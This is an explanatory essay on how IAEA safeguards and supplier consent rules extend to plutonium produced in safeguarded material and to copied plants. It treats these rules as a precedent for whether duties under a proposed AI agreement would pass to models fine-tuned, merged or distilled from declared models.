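# Nuclear safeguards on derived material and supplier consent rights as a precedent for AI models derived from declared models

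## Background: how nuclear material and AI models give rise to new ones

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to forbidden uses. Safeguards extend beyond the fuel or reactor that a state first placed under control to the plutonium that forms inside safeguarded fuel, and the country that sold the fuel often keeps a say over what the buyer does with that plutonium. AI developers also make new models from existing ones, by training a model a little further, blending two models into one, or teaching a new model to imitate an older one. Several groups have proposed international agreements to control the training of powerful models. Requiring states to report such models to an inspecting body would raise the question of whether the duties attached to a reported model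 pass to the models people make from it. Nuclear law has had rules on a similar problem since the 1960s.

### From uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235 nuclei, which releases energy and more neutrons that can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 does not sustain such a reaction. Most power reactors therefore run on uranium in which an enrichment plant has raised the share of uranium-235, usually to between 3 and 5 per cent. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classifies uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as low enriched and uranium with 20 per cent or more as high enriched.

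The uranium-238 in the fuel does not sit idle. A nucleus that captures a neutron becomes uranium-239, which is unstable. It emits an electron and turns into neptunium-239, which emits another and turns into plutonium-239:

uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

The change from uranium-238 to plutonium-239 takes a few days, according to *Transforming a fertile nucleus into a fissile nucleus*, an explainer from the French institute for nuclear and particle physics (IN2P3). Slow neutrons can split plutonium-239, as they can uranium-235, so the reactor has turned a material that could not sustain a chain reaction into one that can. This happens in every reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel, whether or not the operator wants plutonium.

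Much of the new plutonium splits inside the reactor, supplying over a third of the energy in most nuclear power plants, according to *Plutonium*, a reference article from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The rest leaves the reactor in the used fuel. A typical 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor discharges about 25 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing up to 290 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. One such reactor can therefore produce up to about 36 significant quantities a year as a by-product of making electricity.

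Plutonium in used fuel is not ready for a weapon. It lies dispersed among uranium and intensely radioactive fission products, and someone has to extract it by reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from the rest. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn various starting materials into the metal parts of a bomb, on the assumption that it has already built and tested all the necessary plants:

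| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

Reprocessing spent fuel cuts the time needed to convert its plutonium for use in a weapon from months to weeks, and high enrichment does the same for uranium. Separated plutonium and high enriched uranium therefore cause the most concern, and supplier states take a close interest in who may reprocess their fuel. The World Nuclear Association regards plutonium from ordinary power reactors as poor bomb material, though it accepts that such plutonium can explode. The IAEA classes plutonium of any quality as usable in a weapon without further transmutation or enrichment, unless it is at least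 80 per cent plutonium-238, a heat-producing isotope used to power spacecraft.

Controlling nuclear material makes sense because the material is the hard part of a weapon to obtain. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, note that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device using public information, and that access to nuclear material is the main bottleneck. A state has more resources, but it also needs kilograms of material that inspectors can weigh, sample and seal.

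Separated plutonium can also go back into a reactor as fuel, mixed with uranium, and the uranium-238 in that mixture then yields more plutonium. IN2P3 explains that the reactor makes as much fuel as it uses if, for each plutonium nucleus consumed, an average of one spare neutron converts a nucleus of uranium-238. A single shipment of uranium can therefore produce several generations of derived material, and a rule that covered only the first would soon fail to cover the material that matters.

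### The agency and the supplier

The IAEA's founding statute, which entered into force in 1957, gave the agency the tasks of spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone et al., 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, treats this tension between control and cooperation as the "conundrum" at the root of the system.

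Most states accept safeguards because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. All parties promise not to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce weapon-usable material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards will apply to the material concerned. In exchange, the treaty affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy.

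In June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Nearly all of these agreements are comprehensive, meaning they cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, wherever it came from. The five nuclear-weapon states have instead voluntarily offered some or all of their civil plants for inspection. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA applies item-specific safeguards under a document known as INFCIRC/66. These safeguards cover only the material, plants and equipment that an agreement lists, and what those items produce.

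In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, new plutonium is safeguarded because it is nuclear material in peaceful use on that state's territory, regardless of its origin. Under an item-specific agreement, coverage depends on origin, so the same plutonium would not be safeguarded if it came from an unlisted reactor running on unlisted fuel. An AI agreement that covered only reported models would resemble the item-specific kind. Without a rule about origins, it would not cover anything made from those models. Item-specific agreements also prohibit any military use of the listed items, whereas comprehensive agreements aim only to keep material out of nuclear explosives. Under a comprehensive agreement, a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

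Safeguards involve routine measurement on a large scale. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency aims to detect diversion early enough to deter it, but it has no power to force its way into a site. Iran has refused inspectors access to the facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and in September 2026 the agency's Board of Governors voted 23 to 3 to report the country to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and because both hold vetoes in the council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) rates action there as unlikely. The NPT's review conference had also ended in deadlock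 over Iran that May, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). Any scheme modelled on safeguards would have the same weakness, because inspectors can report a breach but the response depends on governments.

Supplier states impose a separate layer of control. Before selling reactors or fuel, a country usually concludes a cooperation agreement with the buyer, who promises peaceful use and accepts conditions on what it receives. The agreement may give the supplier consent rights, which allow it to approve or refuse later acts such as reprocessing the fuel or transferring it to a third country. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires several of these rights in American agreements. Since 1978, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, have also published common export guidelines, which include controls on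 retransfer.

The layers used to overlap. Under some early cooperation agreements, the supplier did the inspections because the IAEA's own system was not yet working, and the parties later asked the agency to take over. Today the layers have different functions, though both may apply to the same plutonium. IAEA inspectors check that the plutonium is in its recorded location and that its use is peaceful. The supplier's government decides whether the holder may separate, ship or sell it, and can refuse even when the inspectors have found nothing wrong.

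### Weights, training and imitation

Lackner and Kara define an AI model as a computational system that uses machine learning to recognise patterns in data and make predictions about new data. The model's weights store what it has learned. They are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and fairly standard software can run the model. The weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost, and copying leaves the original intact, whereas a reactor uses up uranium-238 as it makes plutonium.

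Developers set a model's weights by training it. The first stage, pre-training, has traditionally been the most expensive. A language model starts with random weights and processes an enormous body of text, split into short pieces called tokens. It predicts each next token, and an algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because these all help it predict the text.

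Engineers measure the effort in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

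Fine-tuning continues the same process from the finished weights, on a smaller and more selective dataset. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred books, would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula, or 150,000 times fewer than pre-training.

A run of that size can still change the model's behaviour greatly, because the model already gained its general ability in pre-training, and fine-tuning mostly changes which parts of that ability it uses, and on what. A few thousand examples of questions with good answers will turn a system that merely continues text into one that follows instructions. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in much the same way, and a short further run by somebody else can undo the refusals. Fine-tuning can also add specialist material that was missing from the original data. However, the leading developers now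 also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a finished model practises tasks and receives scores for its attempts. This can add abilities that the original model did not have.

People also derive models in other ways. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, and compression shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Distillation doesn't require access to the original's weights. A developer asks a strong model, the "teacher", many questions and trains another model, the "student", to reproduce its answers. The student may have a different design and be a tenth of the size, and its developer may never have had more than ordinary paid access to the teacher, but the student still gains some of the teacher's ability. "Derived model" here therefore covers any model made from another model's weights or outputs.

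### Would the duties pass on?

Declared weights, meaning weights that a state or developer has reported under an international agreement, exist only in proposals. No treaty requires anyone to declare a model, and none specifies how models derived from a declared one would be treated.

The gap matters most in a system that uses training compute to decide which models to regulate. Compute is useful for this because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and large runs need many chips in one place. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposed AI agreements and verification schemes, finds four that set numerical limits. Their outright prohibitions on training start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, and licensing or monitoring, where they provide for it, starts at 10²² or 10²⁵. Only one sets a numerical limit on further training of an existing model, at 10²³ operations.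 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes a limit of this kind, and its definition of the limit mentions models that developers had trained before the agreement.

The original model in the example above took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so an agreement with a trigger of 10²⁵ would subject its developer to oversight. If an armed force then obtained the weights, it could fine-tune them on its own operational reports to produce a system that recommends targets. The trigger is more than 80,000 times larger than this fine-tuning run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The special ceiling for further training is about 800 times larger than the run, and the lowest monitoring threshold in the survey is about 80 times larger. If the agreement applies to each training run separately, the military version counts as a new,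 minor model with no reporting requirements, although nearly all of its ability came from the model under oversight.

One remedy would be to count all the computation in a model's history, so that the fine-tuned version's total included its parent's 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That would already be a rule about descent, because applying it requires establishing which model the parent was. It would also handle distillation badly. Training a student model with 10 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of the large model's output takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, again below every threshold in the survey. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so its developer could plausibly argue that the teacher's computation is not part of its history.

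## Produced material: how safeguards pass from an item to what it makes

The governments that wrote the IAEA's founding statute in 1956 gave the agency powers over what a reactor makes. Without those powers, a buyer of uranium could have argued that safeguards did not cover the plutonium made from it, because plutonium is a different element, the seller never delivered any, and the fuel contained none on arrival. The developer of a student model could make a similar argument.

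Under Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA statute, the agency may approve the method a state uses to reprocess spent fuel, but only to ensure that the method does not lend itself to military diversion and meets health and safety standards. It may require the state to keep any "special fissionable material" recovered or formed as a by-product in peaceful use under continuing safeguards, either in research or in reactors the state has named. To prevent stockpiling, it may also require the state to deposit with the agency any material beyond what those uses need, but it must return the deposit promptly when the state requests it for a permitted use. Special fissionable material means plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium and anything containing them. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are classed separately as source material.

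Because the article extends to by-products, these powers apply even if no one intended to make plutonium. The agency has them only by consent, for projects it assists and for arrangements in which the parties have asked it to apply safeguards, so Article XII does not by itself place any plutonium under safeguards.

### From a power to a rule

The agency's board wrote the working rules in stages. According to the IAEA glossary, the first version, in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal output. The board extended it to larger reactors in 1964, replaced it in 1965, and added provisions for reprocessing plants in 1966 and for conversion and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. The resulting document is the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), usually cited as INFCIRC/66/Rev.2.

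INFCIRC/66 is a stock of provisions for use in agreements, and each provision binds a state only when the state signs an agreement that includes it. Paragraph 16 is mild. It describes the continuation of safeguards on produced material as "desirable". The operative rule is in paragraph 19, which, apart from exemptions and endings, puts nuclear material under safeguards on any of these grounds:

- (a) the material came to the state under an agreement for an IAEA project;
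- (b) the parties to an arrangement between states, such as a sale of fuel, submitted it to safeguards;
- (c) the state submitted it on its own initiative;
- (d) a plant that itself came under safeguards in one of those ways produced, processed or used the material;
- (e) the material formed in safeguarded nuclear material, or by the use of it;
- (f) the state put it under safeguards as an agreed substitute for other material.

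Each ground applies to material that "is being or has been" supplied, used or produced. Fuel used in a safeguarded reactor therefore stays under safeguards after it leaves, until a condition for ending them is met.

### Descent through a plant and descent through material

Grounds (d) and (e) both extend safeguards to new material, but in different ways. If a state buys a reactor under an agreement that requires safeguards and fuels it with uranium from its own mines, ground (d) covers the uranium and the plutonium that forms in it. The uranium has no connection to any supplier, but its use in the reactor is enough. Processing is also enough. If the state sends fuel from a wholly domestic reactor through a safeguarded reprocessing plant, the plutonium comes out under safeguards, even though the plant only separated what the reactor had already made.

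Ground (e) covers the reverse case, where the state builds its own reactor and buys the fuel. The word "in" applies to plutonium that forms inside the purchased fuel, and "by the use of" extends the rule to material outside it. For example, an operator could surround the reactor core with domestic uranium and let neutrons from the purchased fuel convert some of it to plutonium. That plutonium would contain no atoms from the purchased fuel, but it would have formed by the use of safeguarded material.

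The two routes together leave one combination uncovered:

| | Safeguarded reactor | Unlisted domestic reactor |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguarded fuel** | Plutonium covered under (d) and (e) | Plutonium covered under (e) |
| **Unlisted domestic fuel** | Plutonium covered under (d) | Plutonium not covered |

A safeguarded plant brings everything it handles under safeguards for as long as the plant itself remains safeguarded, but an unlisted plant that takes in safeguarded material is inspected only while it holds that material. The annex on reprocessing plants, for example, allows the state and the agency to agree that inspectors will start with the fuel storage area, follow the fuel into the rest of the plant, and stop when no safeguarded material remains. Likewise, the operator of an unlisted reactor can burn a load of purchased fuel under safeguards and then return to domestic fuel, and ground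 (e) does not cover the plutonium produced in that domestic fuel.

An AI agreement could use either route. A rule based on ground (d) would cover every model that developers trained in a declared data centre, whatever it started from. A rule based on ground (e) would cover every model that developers made from declared weights, wherever they did the work. If the armed force in the earlier example did its fine-tuning on its own computers, only the second rule would cover the resulting model.

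### One batch through several generations

Suppose a state without a comprehensive agreement buys low enriched uranium under an arrangement that requires safeguards, and burns it in a reactor of its own design. Ground (b) covers the fuel. After a year's operation, the used fuel contains 290 kilograms of plutonium, the upper figure for a typical large reactor. Ground (e) covers this plutonium because it formed in safeguarded fuel.

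The state then reprocesses the fuel in a plant that it also built itself. Reprocessing only separates the plutonium that formed in the purchased fuel, so the resulting metal or oxide keeps its safeguarded status. The recovered uranium keeps its status too, because it is what the state originally bought. The agency may inspect while the batch is in the plant, and the number of inspections depends on how much safeguarded material arrives, measured for plutonium in kilograms. Above 5 kilograms a year, inspectors may have access at all times, and above 60, inspection would normally be continuous. A delivery with 290 kilograms is well above both thresholds.

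Next, the state mixes the plutonium with its own depleted uranium to make new fuel, and loads this into a second domestic reactor. There, some of the state's uranium-238 becomes plutonium. The supplier sold neither this reactor nor this uranium, and the enriched uranium it did sell may be in storage hundreds of kilometres away. Safeguards still cover the new plutonium because it was made using safeguarded plutonium.

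The drafting makes this possible. Ground (e) attaches to the products of *safeguarded* material, whereas a rule about the products of *supplied* material would have run out after one generation. A mathematician would call it a recursive definition:

if M is safeguarded, and N forms in M or by the use of M, then N is safeguarded

Once N is safeguarded, the rule applies in turn to whatever N helps to make. Paragraph 19 sets no limit on the number of generations and no end date, so distance from the original sale does not end safeguards. Safeguards may still end on particular material for other reasons, and paragraph 23 frees part of a reactor's output from them when safeguarded material supplies less than 0.3 of the reactor's fissionable isotopes.

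The amount of plutonium can fall from one generation to the next while its legal status stays the same. If each pass through a reactor and a reprocessing plant returned 70 per cent of the plutonium that went in, the 290 kilograms would shrink to about 203 after one pass and 142 after two. It would take ten passes to fall to roughly 8 kilograms, one significant quantity. A reactor that made as much plutonium as it used would keep the full 290 kilograms in circulation indefinitely, and a rule limited to two generations would release all of it at the third.

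### Exemptions for small quantities

A rule that follows every product would, on its own, send inspectors after laboratory samples. Paragraph 21 lets a state ask the agency to exempt small amounts, up to a total of 1 kilogram of special fissionable material in the whole state at any one time. Plutonium counts towards the kilogram at its full weight, and uranium counts for less:

- at 20 per cent enrichment or above, weight × enrichment;
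- below 20 per cent but above the natural level, weight × 5 × enrichment².

Enrichment is written as a fraction, so 20 per cent is 0.2, where both formulas give the same result. A state could use its whole allowance on 1 kilogram of plutonium, about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 125 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent. It may also exempt 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of strongly depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium.

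Paragraph 22 also exempts material produced in small reactors, with no request needed. One exemption covers plutonium from a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year. At that rate, making a significant quantity would take 80 years. Another covers material produced in a reactor with a maximum thermal power below 3 megawatts, as long as the exempt reactors in the state do not exceed 6 megawatts in total. By comparison, large power reactors produce around 3,000 megawatts of heat.

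INFCIRC/66 gives no reason for these figures, but its other provisions suggest one. The agency must keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards and avoid hampering a state's development. Even without an exemption, a reactor gets no routine inspections if its inventory, yearly throughput and possible yearly output are each at or below 1 effective kilogram, a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. The exemptions spare universities and research institutes the paperwork for amounts of material too small to make a bomb.

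The allowance for small reactors is the more generous of the two in the worst case. As a rule of thumb, a reactor running on natural uranium makes a little under 1 gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. Reactors totalling 6 megawatts and running continuously could make about 2 kilograms a year, or a significant quantity in roughly four years. Small research reactors seldom run continuously, and many use enriched fuel that yields much less plutonium. The exemption also leaves purchased fuel under safeguards, so until someone separates the plutonium, it remains in fuel rods that inspectors still count.

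An exemption also stops safeguards from passing to later generations of material. Exempt plutonium is not safeguarded material, so on a plain reading ground (e) does not cover what a state makes with it. The ceilings keep this gap small for plutonium, because a tenth of a kilogram of exempt plutonium does not grow unless a reactor adds to it. Model weights can be reproduced without a comparable limit, and an AI agreement that exempted small models would need to decide whether the exemption also covered models derived from them.

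### Coverage without pedigree

The NPT led to a different approach, set out in INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints it beside INFCIRC/66. The first paragraph of INFCIRC/153 covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere, which replaces the whole list of grounds in paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/66. Safeguards therefore also cover the fourth combination in the table, domestic fuel in a domestic reactor, and inspectors don't need to trace plutonium to a particular sale.

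If a state has only item-specific agreements, plutonium that inspectors have no record of may still be lawful. A comprehensive agreement requires the state to place all plutonium in peaceful use under safeguards and account for it. The agency can then draw up a balance for each accounting area and report how much material is missing, within stated limits of accuracy.

Item-specific agreements cover less within a country than comprehensive agreements do, but they can cover more kinds of things. Comprehensive agreements deal with nuclear material, while item-specific ones can also list equipment and heavy water, a form of water that lets certain reactors run on natural uranium. The agency applies its safeguards on heavy water under item-specific agreements.

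Under paragraph 24 of INFCIRC/153, a state that moves to a comprehensive agreement can have safeguards under its older agreements suspended while the comprehensive agreement is in force. If the IAEA once helped the state with a project, the state's promise not to use that help for any military purpose continues.

An AI agreement could avoid most arguments about descent in the same way, by covering every model of a defined kind in a country, regardless of who made it or what it was made from. Inspectors would still need to find unreported models. Comprehensive safeguards have had this difficulty too. The agency concludes that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only after it has also looked for undeclared material, normally with the wider access that an additional protocol provides. The EU (2026), in a statement to the agency's board in June, said that 75 states had that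 conclusion for 2025. The evaluation was still going on for another 63 states that have both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol.

### The states where origin still decides

Item-specific agreements now operate in states outside the NPT, in practice India, Israel and Pakistan, according to a tutorial on safeguards by the NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks. None of the three could easily join the treaty, because each would have to do so as a non-nuclear-weapon state and give up any weapons it has. The treaty reserves nuclear-weapon status for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India first exploded one in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, while Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

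India, Israel and Pakistan accept item-specific safeguards largely because they buy from abroad, and the NPT's export rule binds their suppliers. At the end of 2023 the IAEA listed one such agreement in force with Israel, six with India and ten with Pakistan, whose agreements date from 1962 to 2017. Separately, the IAEA counted three NPT members at the end of 2024 that had not yet concluded a comprehensive agreement. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force.

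Item-specific agreements account for a small part of the agency's work. At the end of 2023 they covered 6,323 significant quantities of nuclear material out of 235,939 worldwide, or 2.7 per cent:

| Material under item-specific agreements | Significant quantities |
|---|---|
| Plutonium in used fuel and reactor cores | 4,119 |
| Separated plutonium | 5 |
| High enriched uranium | 2 |
| Low enriched uranium | 471 |
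| Natural and depleted uranium, and thorium | 1,726 |

Nearly two-thirds of the total is plutonium in used fuel and reactor cores. If these agreements covered only the uranium and plants on their original lists, they would miss most of the weapon-usable material they now control.

In 2023, the agency applied safeguards at 26 facilities under these agreements, including 18 power reactors, three research reactors and three fuel fabrication plants. None was an enrichment or reprocessing plant, although India and Pakistan operate both kinds. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that inspectors do not have access to all nuclear facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan. The agency's annual finding for these countries therefore covers only the items under safeguards. For 2024, it concluded that those items had remained in peaceful activities, and it drew no conclusion about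 the plutonium that the three countries make from their own fuel in their own unlisted reactors.

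## Copied plants: how safeguards follow transferred knowledge

A state that buys a reprocessing plant usually also receives drawings, manuals and training. Suppose the state uses them to build a second plant on its own, then uses that plant to reprocess fuel from an unlisted domestic reactor. Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/66 does not cover the resulting plutonium, because the state has used neither a safeguarded plant nor safeguarded material. Only knowledge passed from the first plant to the second, much as only ability passes from a teacher model to a student model in distillation.

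Between 1975 and 1978, supplier states wrote rules to extend safeguards to copied plants. The simplest rule covers a plant if its builders used transferred know-how. Because that is hard to prove, some rules also treat a plant as copied if it resembles the supplied technology and appears within a set period.

### The American rule

Section 123a(9) of the US Atomic Energy Act (*Title 42*, U.S. Code) covers weapon-usable material, reactors, and plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium if a country makes them "by or through the use of" sensitive nuclear technology received under a civil cooperation agreement with the United States. The country must guarantee that they will be subject to every requirement in the subsection, including American consent rights over reprocessing. Because use of the technology is enough to trigger these requirements, a copied plant comes under the same conditions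 as one shipped from the United States.

Sensitive nuclear technology means non-public information important to designing, building, operating or maintaining a reprocessing, enrichment or heavy water plant, and can include the results of joint research. In the Federal Register's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2013), the US government put electrochemical recycling, which separates spent fuel with an electric current, in this category. American and South Korean scientists were studying the method together, and the government recognised that South Korea might eventually apply the results to its own spent fuel.

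The president may exempt an agreement from the guarantee if requiring the guarantee would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defence. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it.

The section contains no time limit and no test of similarity. Coverage depends on whether a plant's designers used the transferred technology, so a plant built forty years after the transfer is covered if they did, while an identical plant designed independently is not. Someone therefore has to establish what the designers used. The evidence is in the buyer's laboratories and its engineers' memories, and a buyer that wants an uninspected plant has good reason to withhold it.

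### Presuming that a plant is a copy

West Germany and Brazil signed a large nuclear deal in June 1975 that included uranium enrichment technology. They then concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which the IAEA published in French as *Texte de l'accord de garanties du 26 février 1976* (1976). Article 2 bans any military or explosive use of plants that either country designs, builds or operates with technical information from the other. The ban also covers nuclear material from those plants, including later generations of that material.

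Article 3 deals with how to prove copying. When a government first transfers information in one of five fields, such as isotope separation or reprocessing, it must send the IAEA an adequate description. Any nuclear plant or specified equipment that the receiving country designs, builds or operates in the 20 years after that notice counts as a copy if it relies on physical or chemical processes that are the same, or essentially the same, as those in the description. Inspectors can therefore compare processes and dates without having to find out where the designers got their ideas.

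The receiving government reports copied plants to the IAEA. If the supplier believes a report is due, it must promptly consult the receiving government, and if they disagree, both must immediately tell the agency. The IAEA keeps an inventory of plants and material for each country, and a separate list describing the information each country has received.

France used a narrower test in its agreement with Pakistan over a reprocessing plant, which the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (1976) reproduces. The presumption applies to "any reprocessing facility using solvent extraction", in which operators dissolve spent fuel in acid and draw out the uranium and plutonium with an organic liquid. Since this is the standard method of reprocessing, the presumption would have covered almost any plant that Pakistan was likely to build. The agreement gives no number of years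 and leaves France and Pakistan to settle the period and inform the IAEA.

Under Article 28, the French agreement ends once safeguards have ended on everything it covers, but it comes back into force at once if Pakistan later builds or operates a reprocessing plant with French information. This matters because engineers will still know how to build a plant after their state has dismantled one.

Both agreements also restricted the export of the know-how. Brazil could pass German information to a third country only if the IAEA had arranged to apply safeguards to its use, and Pakistan could pass on French information only under the same condition. The presumption of copying would not have covered these transfers, because it applies only to plants in the receiving country.

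France made at least two similar agreements with other buyers. Its agreement with South Korea covers French supplies and "added items made or used on the basis of information supplied by France", according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 22 September 1975*. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (1976) records that South Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force less than two months later. After that, inspectors no longer needed a link to France to cover plutonium from a Korean copy of a French plant. South Africa had no comprehensive agreement at the time. An editor's note to *France-International Atomic Energy Agency-South Africa* (1977) describes provisions under which transferred information triggers safeguards there too.

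### The suppliers' common version

In January 1978, fifteen governments sent the IAEA their first common export guidelines, which the agency published as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). Under the section on safeguards triggered by the transfer of technology, a supplier should obtain two promises from the buyer before transferring a reprocessing, enrichment or heavy water plant, its critical components or the related technology. The first is that IAEA safeguards will apply to any plant "of the same type" built in the buyer's country during an agreed period. The second is that a safeguards agreement will always be in force for plants that the buyer, or the supplier in consultation with the buyer, identifies as using transferred technology.

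An annex defines a plant's type by the process it uses. It lists four processes for enriching uranium (gaseous diffusion, gas centrifuge, jet nozzle and vortex), one for reprocessing fuel and three for making heavy water. If the supplied technology makes a centrifuge plant possible, for example, every other centrifuge plant is of the same type. The agreed period must be at least 20 years. During that period there is a "conclusive presumption", which no evidence can overturn, that any plant of the same type used the transferred technology.

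| | West Germany–Brazil, 1976 | France–Pakistan, 1976 | Suppliers' guidelines, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plants** | Any nuclear plant or specified equipment | Reprocessing plants and equipment | Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water plants |
| **Test for plants** | Same or essentially the same process as described to the IAEA | Solvent extraction | Same process, from a list of eight |
| **Period** | 20 years | Left to the two governments | At least 20 years |
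| **Start** | Notice to the IAEA | Left to the two governments | First operation of a supplied plant, or of one of the same type built after the transfer |

The guidelines were statements of national policy, so a buyer was bound only once it signed an agreement containing the promises. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each stated in an accompanying letter that it did not yet have the laws to implement the technology rules fully. The guidelines also defined technology narrowly, as "technical data in physical form" that the supplier had designated as important. This could include a blueprint but not an engineer's training. The agreements with Brazil and Pakistan covered designated information in any form.

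### One plant inside the rule and one outside

Suppose a state buys a gas centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in fast rotors. The plant starts operating in 1980, and the state has agreed to the minimum period of 20 years. In 1994 the state opens a second centrifuge plant, with rotors that its own engineers designed. The presumption applies because the process is the same and the date falls within the period. The state must therefore accept safeguards on the second plant, even if the engineers' notebooks show that every part of the design was original. Safeguards continue after 2000, because the agreed period limits which new plants the presumption covers, not how long inspections last.

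Now suppose that the plant opened in 1994 uses gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through porous barriers. The annex treats this as a different process, so the presumption does not apply. The plant could still come under safeguards if the supplier, after consulting the state, identified it as using transferred technology. The supplier would have to make that case itself, perhaps by pointing to the same pumps or seals in both plants.

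Timing can produce the same result. If the 20-year period started in 1980, a centrifuge plant that opens in 2001 falls outside it. But the guidelines also let the period run from the first operation of "a facility of the same type built after the transfer of technology". This phrase was probably meant for buyers who receive drawings but no plant. Read literally, it could also start a new 20-year period when the second centrifuge plant opened in 1994, which would cover the 2001 plant.

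Brazil's case shows the limit of tying the presumption to a particular process. West Germany sold Brazil jet-nozzle enrichment technology, which blows uranium gas at high speed along a curved wall. Meanwhile, the Brazilian navy developed centrifuges in a secret programme outside safeguards, which the government made public in 1987. The 1978 guidelines list the two as separate processes, and it would have been hard to call them "essentially the same" under the 1976 agreement. A state could therefore learn a good deal about handling uranium gas from its supplier and still avoid the presumption by choosing a different enrichment process.

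### Independent invention

The main objection to a conclusive presumption is that it treats a state that developed its plant independently as if it had copied one. The guidelines exclude published information from their definition of technology, which suggests that states may use it freely. But a state that builds a centrifuge plant within the period, entirely from published work, cannot benefit from the exclusion, because the presumption prevents it from showing that it used only published work. The exclusion matters only for other kinds of plant, or after the period has ended.

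An honest inventor whose plant counts as a copy must accept limits on its use as well as inspections. Under the agreements with Brazil and Pakistan, such a plant may not serve any military purpose, including those that a comprehensive agreement would permit. The Brazilian navy wanted enriched uranium for submarine reactors. The 1976 agreement would have forbidden that use if it had covered the navy's centrifuges, even if Brazilian engineers had invented every part.

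One defence of the rule is that the buyer accepts it in advance, in exchange for something valuable. A state that expects to invent its own centrifuges can refuse a foreign centrifuge plant or buy a different kind of plant. A rebuttable presumption would be weak, because the buyer would hold nearly all the evidence and could write design records after the fact. A state that uses the plant only for electricity also loses little by admitting inspectors. These arguments are fairly strong for a government that has signed a contract for a plant. They would be weaker for an AI developer who had bought ordinary access to a chatbot or had never dealt with the supplier.

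In the 1978 letters, Italy stated that the guidelines could not limit its rights and obligations under existing treaties, and mentioned in particular the NPT article on peaceful nuclear energy. The Soviet Union thought the guidelines did not go far enough and wanted suppliers to require safeguards on *all* nuclear activities of any non-nuclear-weapon state that received listed items. Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland took the same position. Safeguards would then cover every nuclear plant in such a state, so nobody would need to decide whether a particular plant was a copy.

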